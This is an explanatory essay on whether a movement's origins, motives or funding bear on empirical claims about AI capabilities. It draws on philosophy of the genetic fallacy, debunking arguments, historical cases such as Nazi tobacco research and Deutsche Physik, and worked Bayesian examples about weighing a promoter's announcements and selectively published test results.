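# Whether the origins of a movement bear on empirical claims about AI capabilities

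## What is an argument from origins, and which claims about AI is it used against?

An argument from origins judges a claim by how the claim, or the movement that holds it, came about. Philosophers usually call it a "genetic argument", from "genesis". Such arguments are common on both sides of the public debate about artificial intelligence. Some people say that artificial general intelligence is a eugenicist dream, so the claims made for AI are hype. Others say that the critics deny AI's abilities because they hate the tech industry. Both arguments draw a conclusion about machines from alleged facts about people.

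Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. The conclusions at issue are capability claims, which are empirical claims about what an AI system can do now or will be able to do by some date.

### The groups

The AGI companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train many of the most capable models and sell access to them. The AI safety community works on the danger that people will lose control of powerful AI, which in the worst case could lead to human extinction. Many of its members come from effective altruism or from the rationalists. Effective altruism is a community and strand of moral philosophy concerned with doing the most good with the resources one has. The rationalists gathered around online forums such as LessWrong to improve their reasoning. "The AGI movement" here covers everyone who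 tries to build AGI or organises around the prospect of it, including those who fear it. Its critics work largely in AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. Others write from the political left more broadly.

The groups clashed in public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter drew over 30,000 signatures and an angry reply from researchers on AI's social harms, who objected that it dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded damage the industry was already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) begin *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* with this quarrel, then argue that the picture of two camps is a caricature.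 The camps overlap and disagree internally. Both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. Open-source developers, regulators and the accelerationists who call themselves "e/acc" fit neither camp. An argument from origins that makes a charge against "the movement" therefore applies only to the members of whom the charge is true. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of AGI, but Bristow and colleagues note that even they regard it as uncertain how far AI developers and researchers endorse those ideologies.

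The same paper suggests why origins come up so often. It proposes that one root difference between the camps is how probable they think uncontrollable AI is, and that this difference affects how much good faith each side sees in the other. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible needs another explanation for why intelligent people devote careers to it, and ideology and money are the obvious candidates. The other side likewise has to explain why anyone doubts a danger it thinks is plain. If people adopt a story about origins because they already disagree about capability, they are reasoning in a circle when they later use that story to support their view of capability.

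### The genetic fallacy

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, defines genetic reasoning as any attempt to support or discredit a belief, statement or argument by pointing to how it was formed. By this definition, an argument from origins can support a claim about AI ("The engineers who built the system say it can do this, and they should know") or discredit it ("they would say that, they are selling it").

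The term "genetic fallacy" is usually credited to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who published a logic textbook in 1934, although Mortimer Adler had complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a book review eight years earlier. According to Klement, the term at first meant confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the theory's history. Later textbooks broadened the meaning, but they disagree about how far. Some apply the term to any judgement based on origins, favourable or not, some apply it only to rejections, and some classify the fallacy as a form of *ad hominem*, the attack on the speaker. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) quotes the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, who defines the fallacy as judging an assertion's truth by its source rather than by the evidence or argument available for it.

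The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a clear example of an argument from origins in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, and German scientists were among the first to link smoking with cancer. When other countries considered bans, the tobacco industry pointed to the Nazi precedent. The argument fails because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking does harm. But Boudry also holds that where no such evidence exists, we can learn a good deal about a belief's credibility from its history, so he thinks the label "genetic fallacy" is misleading.

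The genetic fallacy can be defined as treating a claim's origin as settling whether the claim is true when the origin is irrelevant to its truth or when other evidence exists. An argument from origins may be sound if it does not claim to settle the question, or if the belief has no other support.

People can also commit the fallacy by accepting a view because of its origins. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. It would be a mistake to infer that her position is wrong. If the position had instead cost her campaign contributions, it would be the same mistake to infer that she is right, however much one admired her courage. Similarly, a researcher who gives up a well-paid job to warn about the employer's technology has offered good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people often misjudge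 technologies.

### Discovery and justification

The standard explanation of the fallacy relies on a distinction that the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach (1938) drew in *Experience and Prediction*. He separated the "context of discovery", how a thinker arrives at an idea, from the "context of justification", how the thinker presents and defends it to others. A mathematician may reach a theorem through guesses and false starts, but colleagues assess the published proof.

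Reichenbach also distinguished internal relations, which belong to the content of a science, from external ones, which do not. Astronomers build observatories with telescopes to watch the stars, and that relation is internal to astronomy. Astronomers are also often musical and tend to belong to the bourgeoisie, which may interest a sociologist but is external because it is no part of astronomy's claims about stars. The distinction transfers well to AI. If a company reports a high test score, the fact that its model had seen the questions in training would be internal, because it changes what the score is evidence of, while the founder's admiration for futurist philosophy would be external. Reichenbach granted that the line between the two is not sharp.

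The distinction had political significance when Reichenbach drew it. Ward cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach meant, in part, to deny that a person's characteristics affect the scientific validity of their hypotheses, and that the characteristic he had most in mind was being a Jew. A theory of knowledge that separated the two contexts gave no grounds for distinguishing "Jewish" from "Aryan" science.

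*Freedom in a Scientific Society* (Richardson 2006) argues that Reichenbach wanted scientists to be free to adopt ideas as they chose, provided that others could check the results. One of Reichenbach's examples is an engineer who sees an unexpected rise of current in a vacuum tube. The engineer inspects the wires and batteries, then swaps in a tube whose behaviour is already known. None of these checks depends on the engineer's opinions. The requirement counts against AI companies when only the developer can examine a system, because outsiders then cannot run a check equivalent to swapping the tube and have to judge the developer instead.

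Philosophers have since qualified the distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, most do not read it as a sequence in time; people develop and test a theory in the same period. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, discusses Paul Hoyningen-Huene's proposal that the useful part of the distinction is the difference between describing how people think and evaluating whether they think well. On that reading, the same fact can be part of both the description and the evaluation. Ward borrows an example from Larry Wright, in which a clunking noise causes a driver to believe that the car needs servicing and is also a good reason to believe it. Similarly, a programmer may come to think that a model can repair software because she watched it repair hers. The history of her belief includes her evidence, so nobody should ask her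 to set that history aside.

### Three things called "origins"

A movement's **intellectual ancestry** is the line of ideas it developed from. One charge about ancestry is that AI safety grew out of eugenics, the programme of "improving" humanity by controlling who has children. This charge often concerns people long dead, so whoever makes it needs to explain how the old idea still shapes the present claim. A movement can also abandon the ideas it began with, good or bad. Bristow and colleagues make this point about research communities in general, then ask which parts of the safety agenda the suspect ideas have influenced.

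**Moral or political motive** concerns what living people want. Critics have said that the safety community focuses on extinction because it lacks care for harms that fall mainly on minorities. Bristow and colleagues report that some people have in turn dismissed the critics' concerns as a fight over status or as politically one-sided "pet issues". "They hate the tech industry" is also a claim about motive. A person's motive may differ from what the origins of their ideas suggest. Someone can take an idea from a tradition they despise, and a person from a respected intellectual tradition can want something to be true so badly that they stop checking.

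**Money and social recruitment** determine who speaks and who gets heard. Bristow and colleagues list ways in which talk of existential risk benefits technology companies: it advertises the power of their products, invites regulation that burdens smaller rivals, and attracts staff and investors. Media companies gain too, because doom draws readers. But Bristow and colleagues also observe that academics with no stake in the companies can serve corporate interests without intending to, so a claim can benefit companies even when that benefit doesn't explain why the person making it believes it. An argument from money therefore also needs the premise that the gain produced the claim or selected which claims reached the public.

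Recruitment raises a similar issue, even when no one is paid. Critics describe the safety community as mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, and suspect that such a group will overlook harms it does not suffer. AI ethics also recruits selectively, from research on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science, fields that train people to look for harm and power. The boldest argument of this type appears in feminist philosophy. Ward attributes to Jane Flax the view that a belief's origin with a man embedded in a patriarchal society is sufficient reason to reject it as distorted. Because this argument needs no evidence about the particular belief, it cannot distinguish the group's errors from its correct beliefs.

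### Four kinds of claim

"The claims made for AI" is too broad a target for any of these charges, because statements about the same technology can require very different checks, as these four invented examples show.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | "This model solved 80 of the 100 problems in a mathematics test." | The records of the run, and a repeat under the same conditions |
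| General ability inferred from results | "This model can do mathematics as well as a professional." | Other tests and real work, given agreement on what the ability includes |
| Forecast | "Within ten years AI will do most of the economically useful tasks that people do now." | The arrival of the date |
| Interpretation | "This model understands mathematics." | Agreement on what "understands" means, and then a test of that |

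An argument from origins has the least force against a measured result. The tester's identity matters until someone else repeats the test, because a company can publish its best run and omit the rest. Once someone else gets the same score, the company's finances are irrelevant to whether the model solved the problems. Intellectual ancestry hardly matters even before the test is repeated.

Claiming that an AI system has a general ability requires an inference from its test score. Eighty solved problems are only a sample, and someone has to decide that they represent mathematics. Inherited ideas can affect that decision. Bristow and colleagues note that people in the AI debate disagree about whether "intelligence" can be quantified at all. A movement's origins may therefore bear on the inference from the score to the ability without changing the score.

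Forecasts depend most on the person who makes them. Because there is no outcome yet to compare with the prediction, readers have to rely partly on the forecaster's judgement, which hope, fear and salaries can distort. They rely on it less when a forecast extends a published trend, because they can inspect the data and assumptions. If the forecaster says only "trust me, I have seen what is coming", readers have only that person's judgement to rely on.

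Two observers can accept all of a model's test scores, and make the same predictions about next year's, yet still disagree about how to interpret them. One may say that the model understands, while the other dismisses it as "spicy autocorrect". Their intellectual traditions may explain the difference, but identifying those traditions does not show which description is better. If "understands" implies that the model will cope with unfamiliar problems, that part of the dispute is a claim about capability and can be tested.

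### Three conclusions

People who argue from origins often switch between concluding that a claim is false, that it is unsupported, and that the movement's aims are bad, although each conclusion needs its own evidence.

Taking away the grounds offered for a capability claim shows that it is unsupported, but showing that it is false requires a reason to think the system cannot do the thing, such as a fair test that it fails. Klement illustrates the difference with the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. If a man got his belief from the toy, he has no justification for it, but the belief may still be true, because the toy is right half the time. The sensible response is to look for other grounds. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post from the rationalist community, similarly advises readers who discover that their ideas may come from a flawed source to doubt those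 ideas afresh, because people tend to keep a source's conclusions after they have stopped trusting the source.

A movement's bad aims do not make its empirical claims false. The Nazi government had monstrous aims and was right that tobacco is harmful. Nor do a movement's origins show, on their own, that its aims are bad. New Humanist's *Mental manoeuvres the genetic fallacy* warns against judging an idea's moral goodness by its source, just as it warns against judging its truth that way. Bristow and colleagues limit the scope of the moral question with John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the rival conceptions people form of it. Someone can reject a conception of AI safety that gives AGI a grand role in human history while still wanting AI to be safe and accepting that the models write working software.

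Each of the two arguments at the start of this section shifts from a conclusion it could support to one it doesn't. If the dream of AGI were eugenicist, that would be a serious objection to pursuing it. But the charge of "hype" is about evidence, and the eugenics charge contains no evidence about how any model performs. Similarly, if a critic hates the tech industry, that could be a reason to give little weight to their assurances that AI is useless, but it would not show that AI is useful. Many critics claim only that the companies have not proved their case, and a reader who discounts everything those critics say still needs proof from the companies.

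## When does the way a belief arose count against it?

The way a belief arose counts against it most clearly when someone has used that history to support it, which people do more often than they notice. Someone who accepts that AGI is close because "the people building it all think so" treats the engineers' belief as evidence, and assumes they formed it by seeing what their systems can do. A critic may reply that the companies mostly hire people who already believe AGI is close. That reply is also an argument from origins, but it is not a fallacy, because it challenges an assumption about origins that the first argument depends on.

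### Explaining why people believe something

Klement works out the logic of such exchanges, starting with two non-fallacious inferences from good origins. If a woman believes that the cat is on the mat because it is there, her belief is true. If her belief came from a process that is right far more often than wrong, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight with good eyesight, it is probably true.

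Usually, though, we don't know how a belief arose and have to infer it from what would best explain it. Philosophers call this kind of inference "abduction". Klement imagines being sure that Athens will host the 2004 Olympics without remembering where he learned it. He knows that he doesn't form such beliefs at random, so the best explanation is that he read it somewhere reliable, and he concludes that it is probably true. He calls this a "self-referential abductive argument", because it begins with the existence of a belief and ends with the truth of that same belief:

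1. Certain people believe a claim.
2. The best explanation is that the facts caused them to believe it, or that a reliable process led them to it.
3. The claim is therefore probably true.

An opponent can defeat this argument by offering a better explanation for step 2. In one of Klement's examples, someone might argue that the existence of a historical Jesus best explains why whole communities have believed that the scriptures describe a real man's life. An opponent could answer that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. Klement endorses neither explanation, but he considers the opponent's answer legitimate even though it resembles the textbook examples of the genetic fallacy. If the answer succeeds, it removes one argument for Jesus's existence without showing that he never lived.

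An opponent can sometimes cast doubt on a belief without a complete rival explanation of it. A mathematician who has finished a long and surprising proof may trust it because she is usually right about proofs. If a colleague points out that she wrote this one under great stress and pressure to publish, her record is a weaker guide to whether it is correct. But the colleague can still check the proof itself. Similarly, if an engineer vouches for a system the week before its launch, the deadline is a reason to trust the engineer's word less, but it doesn't affect what the system does in a test.

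### Undercutting and rebutting

New information can undermine an inference that was reasonable before. Klement gives the example of a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store. It is reasonable to infer that he will buy something, but not after we notice that he has a ski mask and a pistol.

The American philosopher John Pollock called information of this kind a "defeater" and distinguished two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the grounds for a belief do not support it, though the belief may still be true. Suppose a wall looks red. If its owner says she painted it white, this rebuts the belief that it is red. If you discover that a red lamp is shining on it, this undercuts the belief, because the wall would look red under that lamp whether it was red or white.

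A bad origin normally undercuts a belief, which means it weakens the support for the belief without showing that it is false. To use the origin as evidence that the belief is false, a critic would have to show that the process behind it is what Klement calls "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Such processes are rare. Klement's examples include a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe, and trust in an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions. Wishful thinking is not anti-reliable, because people sometimes want things that are true. A critic who argues that a claim is false because the companies profit from it therefore needs evidence that claims made for profit are usually false.

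Undercutting can still greatly weaken the case for a belief. In Boudry's example on the Blog of the APA, a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from clinical delusions of persecution. The CIA could still be listening, but you would stop taking the idea seriously. Boudry uses the example to argue that philosophers make too much of logical possibility.

The two defeaters also explain the case. Learning of the illness returns you to what you thought before your friend spoke, which was that the CIA was very unlikely to be tapping his phone. Losing the source of a belief makes it less plausible only to the extent that its plausibility depended on that source. If a forecaster turns out to have been guessing, a forecast that AI will replace most accountants in one particular year becomes improbable again, while a forecast that AI will do more accounting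 in ten years than it does now remains plausible.

### The debunking argument

Philosophers call an argument that undercuts a belief by explaining its origin a "debunking argument". Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out its structure:

1. **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. **Epistemic premise:** that process does not track the truth of such claims.
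3. **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth if the beliefs it produces depend on the facts. Flipping a coin doesn't, and neither does the devotion of a mother who, as Kahane notes, would admire what her son did even if he had done the very opposite. This suggests testing a belief by asking whether the person would still hold it if the facts were different. If a company's spokesman would have called the new model a breakthrough however it performed, his statement is no evidence that it is one.

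To establish the causal premise, a debunker has to show that the suspect process explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for a process that tracks the truth. This is more than people usually offer, but it is necessary because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. As Kahane remarks, Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musical, but this doesn't affect his grounds for believing in relativity.

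Kahane tests this requirement on a medical speculation about Karl Marx. Marx may have suffered from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing, and someone has suggested that the disease gave him his ideas about alienation. Even if it did, Marx might have gone on believing them because he later looked for good reasons to support them and found some. The disease would then explain how his belief began but not why he kept it. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the motive that produced the belief also distorts the search for reasons. So to debunk a belief, one has to know why people hold it now.

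Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a person's belief is unjustified, not that nobody could justify it. Kahane adds that both sides of a dispute may hold their views for bad reasons. If money explained the optimism of AI's builders and resentment explained the doubts of their critics, neither group's confidence would be evidence about what AI can do, and the question would remain open.

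Debunking arguments are most powerful when people have no other reasons for a belief. Kahane's main examples are moral intuitions. Many people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the same five. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that evolution gave us a strong aversion to close-up violence, which our ancestors knew, but not to killing by indirect means, which are recent. If he is right, and if evolution does not track moral truth, then the intuition is poor evidence of a moral difference, and people who rely on it alone have no other evidence to offer. Someone who makes a claim about what an AI system can do now is usually in a better position, because people can run the system. Debunking matters more for claims about systems that nobody has built yet.

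A process can also make a consensus misleading without distorting anyone's reasoning. Kahane takes an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any pleasant experience they liked, and most philosophers think our reluctance to plug in refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us. Mulgan points out that many undergraduates are unconvinced, and that few of these students become philosophers. This is a selection effect, which occurs when a process filters which people or results we hear from. The philosophers may each have excellent reasons, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A field that attracts people who already expect AGI, or who already doubt it, has the same problem.

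### When should a believer worry?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is. Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and he was disturbed to think that he might do so only because he had studied at Oxford.

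In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses Cohen's case to ask when such discoveries should change our minds. She defines an irrelevant influence as one that affected a person's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. For example, being born in San Francisco may have influenced what a woman named Elise thinks about gay rights, but it does not bear on whether she is right. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and decisive for another, such as Elise's belief about where she was born. Vavova deliberately leaves open whether an irrelevant influence is harmful, because almost every belief has some, and thoughtful people are not irrational in almost everything they believe.

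White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with a harmless causal explanation. He believes that his friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory is a reason for the belief as well as its cause, so "you just believe that because you remember the name" is no criticism. According to Vavova, White doubts that irrelevant influences undermine beliefs on their own. He argues that discovering such an influence matters only because of something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry that able philosophers who know the same arguments disagree with him, and the fact that he went to Oxford gives him no further reason to worry. If White is right, people who say "you only think that because you work for an AI company" could instead point to the well-informed people outside the company who disagree.

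Ronald Dworkin goes further, holding that someone with good reasons for a belief can simply count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova replies that this would allow people to ignore even the strongest evidence that they had made a mistake. If you learned that a hypnotist had made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you ought to doubt it. That doubt is reasonable even if nobody disagrees with you, which also makes the example awkward for White. Vavova thinks the discovery of an irrelevant influence matters when it is evidence of error.

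Some philosophers would avoid the problem by holding that the same evidence can rationally support different conclusions. If so, two forecasters could study the same data, disagree about when AGI will arrive, and both be rational, even though their training had led them to different conclusions. Vavova answers that people can still violate their own standards. A forecaster who values consistency may discover that wishful thinking has led him to accept two forecasts that cannot both be right. He then has reason to revise them, even if another forecaster could reasonably accept either one.

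Under Vavova's Good Independent Reason Principle, people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. The reason has to be independent of the belief in dispute. Suppose a sceptic says, "AI safety researchers must be in the grip of an ideology, because nobody sensible could think AGI possible." The sceptic's reason depends on the point at issue, so it gives the researchers no ground to revise. If the researchers had repeatedly predicted breakthroughs that failed to arrive, their record would give them good reason to revise, because people can check it whatever they think about AGI.

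Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, identifies "gray cases" between the beliefs we should give up and those we can safely keep. In these cases, learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief worries the believer but doesn't justify giving it up. Yarandi argues that the discovery can still give the believer a practical reason to do something. For a claim about an existing AI system, the obvious response is to run another test.

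### When technical arguments exist

In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of the rationalist community and a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, says it seems odd at first to call reasoning from a belief's causes a fallacy. He asks what could determine how reliable a belief is, if not its causes. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't examine all the positions it has searched, so we trust the move it recommends because we understand the program that produced it.

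Yudkowsky argues that a belief's original cause can differ from its present support. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, which is a very unreliable source of chemical knowledge. But chemists have since confirmed the structure by so many experiments that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky says it wouldn't matter even if the idea had come from a fraudulent spiritualist. Before the experiments, a chemist would have been right to give the idea little credence if the dream was its only support.

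Yudkowsky therefore thinks that origins deserve attention when clear-cut evidence is missing. Hal Finney, a computer scientist who commented on the post, suggested calling this legitimate use of origins "the genetic heuristic", meaning a rule of thumb that helps without guaranteeing the right answer. Yudkowsky cautions that people should be suspicious of accusations about a belief's origins when they already dislike the belief. He also says they should not expect to learn much about a technical question by analysing the personalities involved, and that technical arguments take priority where they exist.

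This priority rule is sound but harder to follow than it looks. Another commenter on the post pointed out that he could not say how chemists know the structure of benzene, let alone repeat their experiments. He accepts their account because he trusts the process by which chemists reach agreement. Most people are in the same position with AI. Technical arguments exist, but most people can't assess them, so the reliability of the experts is a large part of their evidence.

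Technical arguments can also be honest but one-sided. A third commenter imagined a drug company scientist who carefully tests a new drug for one side effect because that effect is the most likely to block its approval. The tests are sound and the drug passes, but nobody has spent much time looking for other side effects. The company's interest is no reason to reject the tests, but it helps an outsider guess which tests are missing. The source's identity adds no information only when the direct evidence is complete, in which case statisticians say the evidence "screens off" the source.

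### Three historical cases

**Tobacco research in Nazi Germany.** Hitler loathed smoking and gave his own money to an institute for research on the dangers of tobacco, according to the Blog of the APA. That would have been a good reason for caution at the time, because scientists who depend on a dictator's favour have a strong incentive to find what he wants, and readers abroad could not easily tell whether that incentive had affected the results.

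But a bad incentive is not enough to establish the causal premise of a debunking argument. Hitler's dislike of smoking may explain why the institute existed without explaining why German lung cancer patients had smoked more than healthy people. In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States, who had no reason to please Hitler, published the same kind of comparison with the same result. After that, the Nazi origin of the earlier work was no reason to doubt the link between smoking and lung cancer.

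**Correlation and regression.** Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also gave statistics two of its basic tools. He found that when parents were three inches taller than average, their children were on average only about two inches taller than average. He called this "regression". He then looked for a general measure of how closely two quantities vary together, and his follower Karl Pearson gave this measure, the correlation coefficient, its standard formula:

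r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y might be the heights of fathers and sons, and x̄ and ȳ their averages. If taller fathers tend to have taller sons, most of the products in the numerator are positive, and so is r. The denominator keeps r between −1 and 1. Ronald Fisher later worked out how far a correlation in a small sample is likely to differ from the true value. Pearson and Fisher both held the chair of eugenics that Galton endowed at University College London.

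The eugenic motive explains why these men wanted to measure inheritance. It has no bearing on whether r lies between −1 and 1, which anyone can prove, but it has more bearing on what they concluded from their correlations. In 1925 Pearson and Margaret Moul used measurements of Jewish schoolchildren in London to argue that Jewish immigrants were on average inferior to the native population. That conclusion depended on decisions about which traits to measure, whom to compare, and how much of any difference to attribute to inheritance. A belief in hereditary rank could influence each of those decisions even if the arithmetic was correct. Pearson's eugenics is therefore a good reason to re-examine the study.

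In the 1950s Fisher argued that smoking and lung cancer might be correlated because a gene caused both, not because smoking caused cancer. He was also a paid consultant to the tobacco industry. His fees were a reason not to accept the suggestion on his authority, but they did not refute it. Evidence refuted it, including the finding that people who stop smoking reduce their risk of lung cancer, even though stopping does not change their genes.

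Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both German winners of the Nobel Prize, led a movement called *Deutsche Physik* ("German physics"), which rejected Einstein's theory of relativity as "Jewish". Their argument fails because they had no evidence that being Jewish leads physicists to false theories. They also had direct evidence about relativity itself. General relativity predicts that the sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the figure calculated from Newton's theory. British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during the eclipse of 1919, and their results favoured Einstein's figure.

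Antisemitism largely explains why Lenard and Stark dismissed relativity so completely, and it is a good reason to give their dismissal no weight. But it does not make relativity true, and physicists still had to answer any technical objection the two men raised. Nor does it discredit their other work. Lenard had earlier made careful measurements of how light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein relied on them in 1905 when he proposed that light comes in packets of energy. Rejecting those measurements because Lenard became a Nazi would repeat his mistake of judging physics by who did it.

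### Does the argument prove too much?

A disreputable origin is not enough to discredit a belief, because nearly every belief has one if traced back far enough. Chemistry owes a good deal to alchemy, and astronomy to astrology. If we rejected every belief with such an origin, we would have to give up nearly all of them, including the belief that a disreputable origin is discrediting. Philosophers' views about debunking arguments also depend partly on where and with whom they studied.

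Kahane finds a version of this problem in ethics. The utilitarian Peter Singer suggests that we may hold our views on abortion and euthanasia because of two thousand years of Christianity. Nietzsche also thought Christianity had distorted our morals, but he would have counted Singer's concern for everyone's welfare among the distortions. Appeals to evolution can likewise count against the views of the person making them. Singer thinks evolution explains why we favour our relatives, and that reason leads us beyond this to impartial concern for all. Kahane compares this to telling a man who counts the blades of grass in his own backyard that he ought to count all the grass in the world, which doesn't help if the counting was pointless to begin with.

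Kahane concludes that debunkers in ethics cannot attack only the intuitions they dislike, because the same argument would undermine many of the beliefs they want to keep. Not everyone accepts this. *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2020) lists Kahane and Vavova among the sceptics about such targeted arguments, and notes that if they are right, philosophers should stop using these arguments in normative ethics.

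Empirical claims are less vulnerable to this difficulty. In ethics we have no agreed way to check intuitions against the facts, so if one is suspect, it is hard to show that another is reliable. But we can check an astrologer's predictions against what happens, and a thermometer against other thermometers. This lets us distinguish processes that produce false beliefs from those that merely have an embarrassing history. The objection therefore defeats the argument that a suspect origin is enough to discredit a belief, but a critic may still have a case if they can show that a particular process makes people unreliable about a particular kind of question. If the process explains only part of a belief, Kahane's discussion suggests lowering confidence in proportion.

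### Conditions for a sound argument

Suppose a critic says that the staff of an AI company expect AGI within five years only because they own shares in the company. The critic has to meet six conditions for this to be a sound reason to discount their forecast.

1. **The alleged origin is real.** The critic needs evidence that the staff own shares and that owning them affects forecasts. A plausible story about greed is not enough.
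2. **It explains why people hold the belief now.** If the staff made the same forecast before they had any shares, or would keep it after selling them, the shares do not explain it. If the company hired them because of the forecast, the critic should be making an argument about selection instead.
3. **There is independent reason to think that the process leads people astray.** Evidence that shareholders in other industries overrate their companies' prospects would count. The critic's own conviction that AGI is far off would not.
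4. **The critic has dealt with the direct evidence.** If the staff have published data and reasoning in support of the forecast, the critic has to examine them before turning to motives.
5. **The conclusion is no stronger than the premises.** The critic may conclude that the staff's confidence is a poor reason to expect AGI within five years. To conclude that AGI will not arrive by then, the critic needs evidence about the technology, or proof that forecasts made in this way are usually false.
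6. **The critic accepts the same test.** If the critic earns a living from books and lectures about AI hype, the staff can ask whether that income explains the critic's doubts, and they have to meet the same conditions when they do.

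## How much should a source's background change one's estimate?

Suppose a company announces that its new system can do some task, and the company will make money if people believe it. That interest weakens the announcement as evidence. How much weight the announcement still deserves depends on how likely the company was to make it if the system could do the task, and how likely if the system could not.

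### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising an estimate when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.30 gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

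A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The probability is the odds divided by 1 plus the odds.

Suppose you think there is a 0.30 probability that a new system can reliably find the errors in legal contracts. An eager promoter would announce this ability with probability 0.95 if the system had it and 0.80 if it did not. If the promoter announces it, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.51 and your estimate rises to about 0.34.

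| Evidence | Probability if the system has the ability | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eager promoter announces the ability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.34 |
| A promoter who is equally likely to announce it either way does so | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.30 |
| The eager promoter stays silent | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| The system passes an independent test | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.79 |

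If a promoter's announcement carries no information, the estimate stays at 0.30. Someone who lowers it because this promoter praises everything is treating an uninformative announcement as evidence against the claim. That would be right only if the promoter were more likely to announce abilities that systems lack than abilities they have, which would make the promoter anti-reliable in Klement's sense. Distrust can also lower the estimate if the 0.30 was based partly on the promoter's earlier announcements.

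A source's eagerness matters only if it changes the likelihood ratio. A reserved company that would announce the ability with probability 0.19 if it were real and 0.16 if it were not has the same ratio as the eager promoter, so its announcement is no stronger as evidence. Likewise, a founder's futurist philosophy matters only if it makes the company more willing to claim abilities that its systems lack.

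Nobody knows such probabilities exactly. The best guide is often the source's record on questions whose answers we now know. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) points out that people who could never calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens, so they can check an astronomer's record. Even a rough guess helps. If you thought the promoter would have announced a missing ability with probability 0.60 instead of 0.80, the announcement would raise your estimate to 0.40, still far below 0.79. You would therefore gain more from finding an independent test than from refining your opinion of the promoter.

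### When evidence screens off its source

Suppose a promoter makes an announcement about an AI system's ability and knows nothing about that ability except what a test showed. Whether the system has the ability then affects the announcement only through the test result.

The announcement is a clue to the result, but it adds nothing once you have seen the result.

The example's numbers can fit this diagram. Suppose the promoter announces the ability 97 percent of the time after a pass and 78 percent of the time after a failure. Combined with the test's own error rates, these figures produce the original 0.95 and 0.80. If you see the system pass, your estimate rises to 0.79. Hearing the announcement afterward doesn't change that estimate. After a pass, the promoter would make the announcement with probability 0.97 whether or not the system has the ability, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The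 promoter's character, finances and philosophy affect only the last arrow, so they also become irrelevant once you have seen the result.

Screening off is weaker if the promoter also has private evidence, such as trials with customers. If that evidence was independent of the test, you could multiply by 1.19 again, and your estimate would reach 0.82. The promoter's word would then be evidence, but much weaker evidence than the test.

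It fails when the source's interests affect the published evidence, which can happen in at least three ways.

**Selective publication.** Suppose a developer runs five versions of the test and publishes one genuine pass without mentioning the other results. If the five results are independent, a system without the ability will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, while a system with the ability almost certainly will. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.4, and the published pass raises the estimate to 0.51 instead of 0.79. If the developer picked the best of twenty results, the estimate would reach only 0.33, slightly lower than the estimate based on the promoter's word alone.

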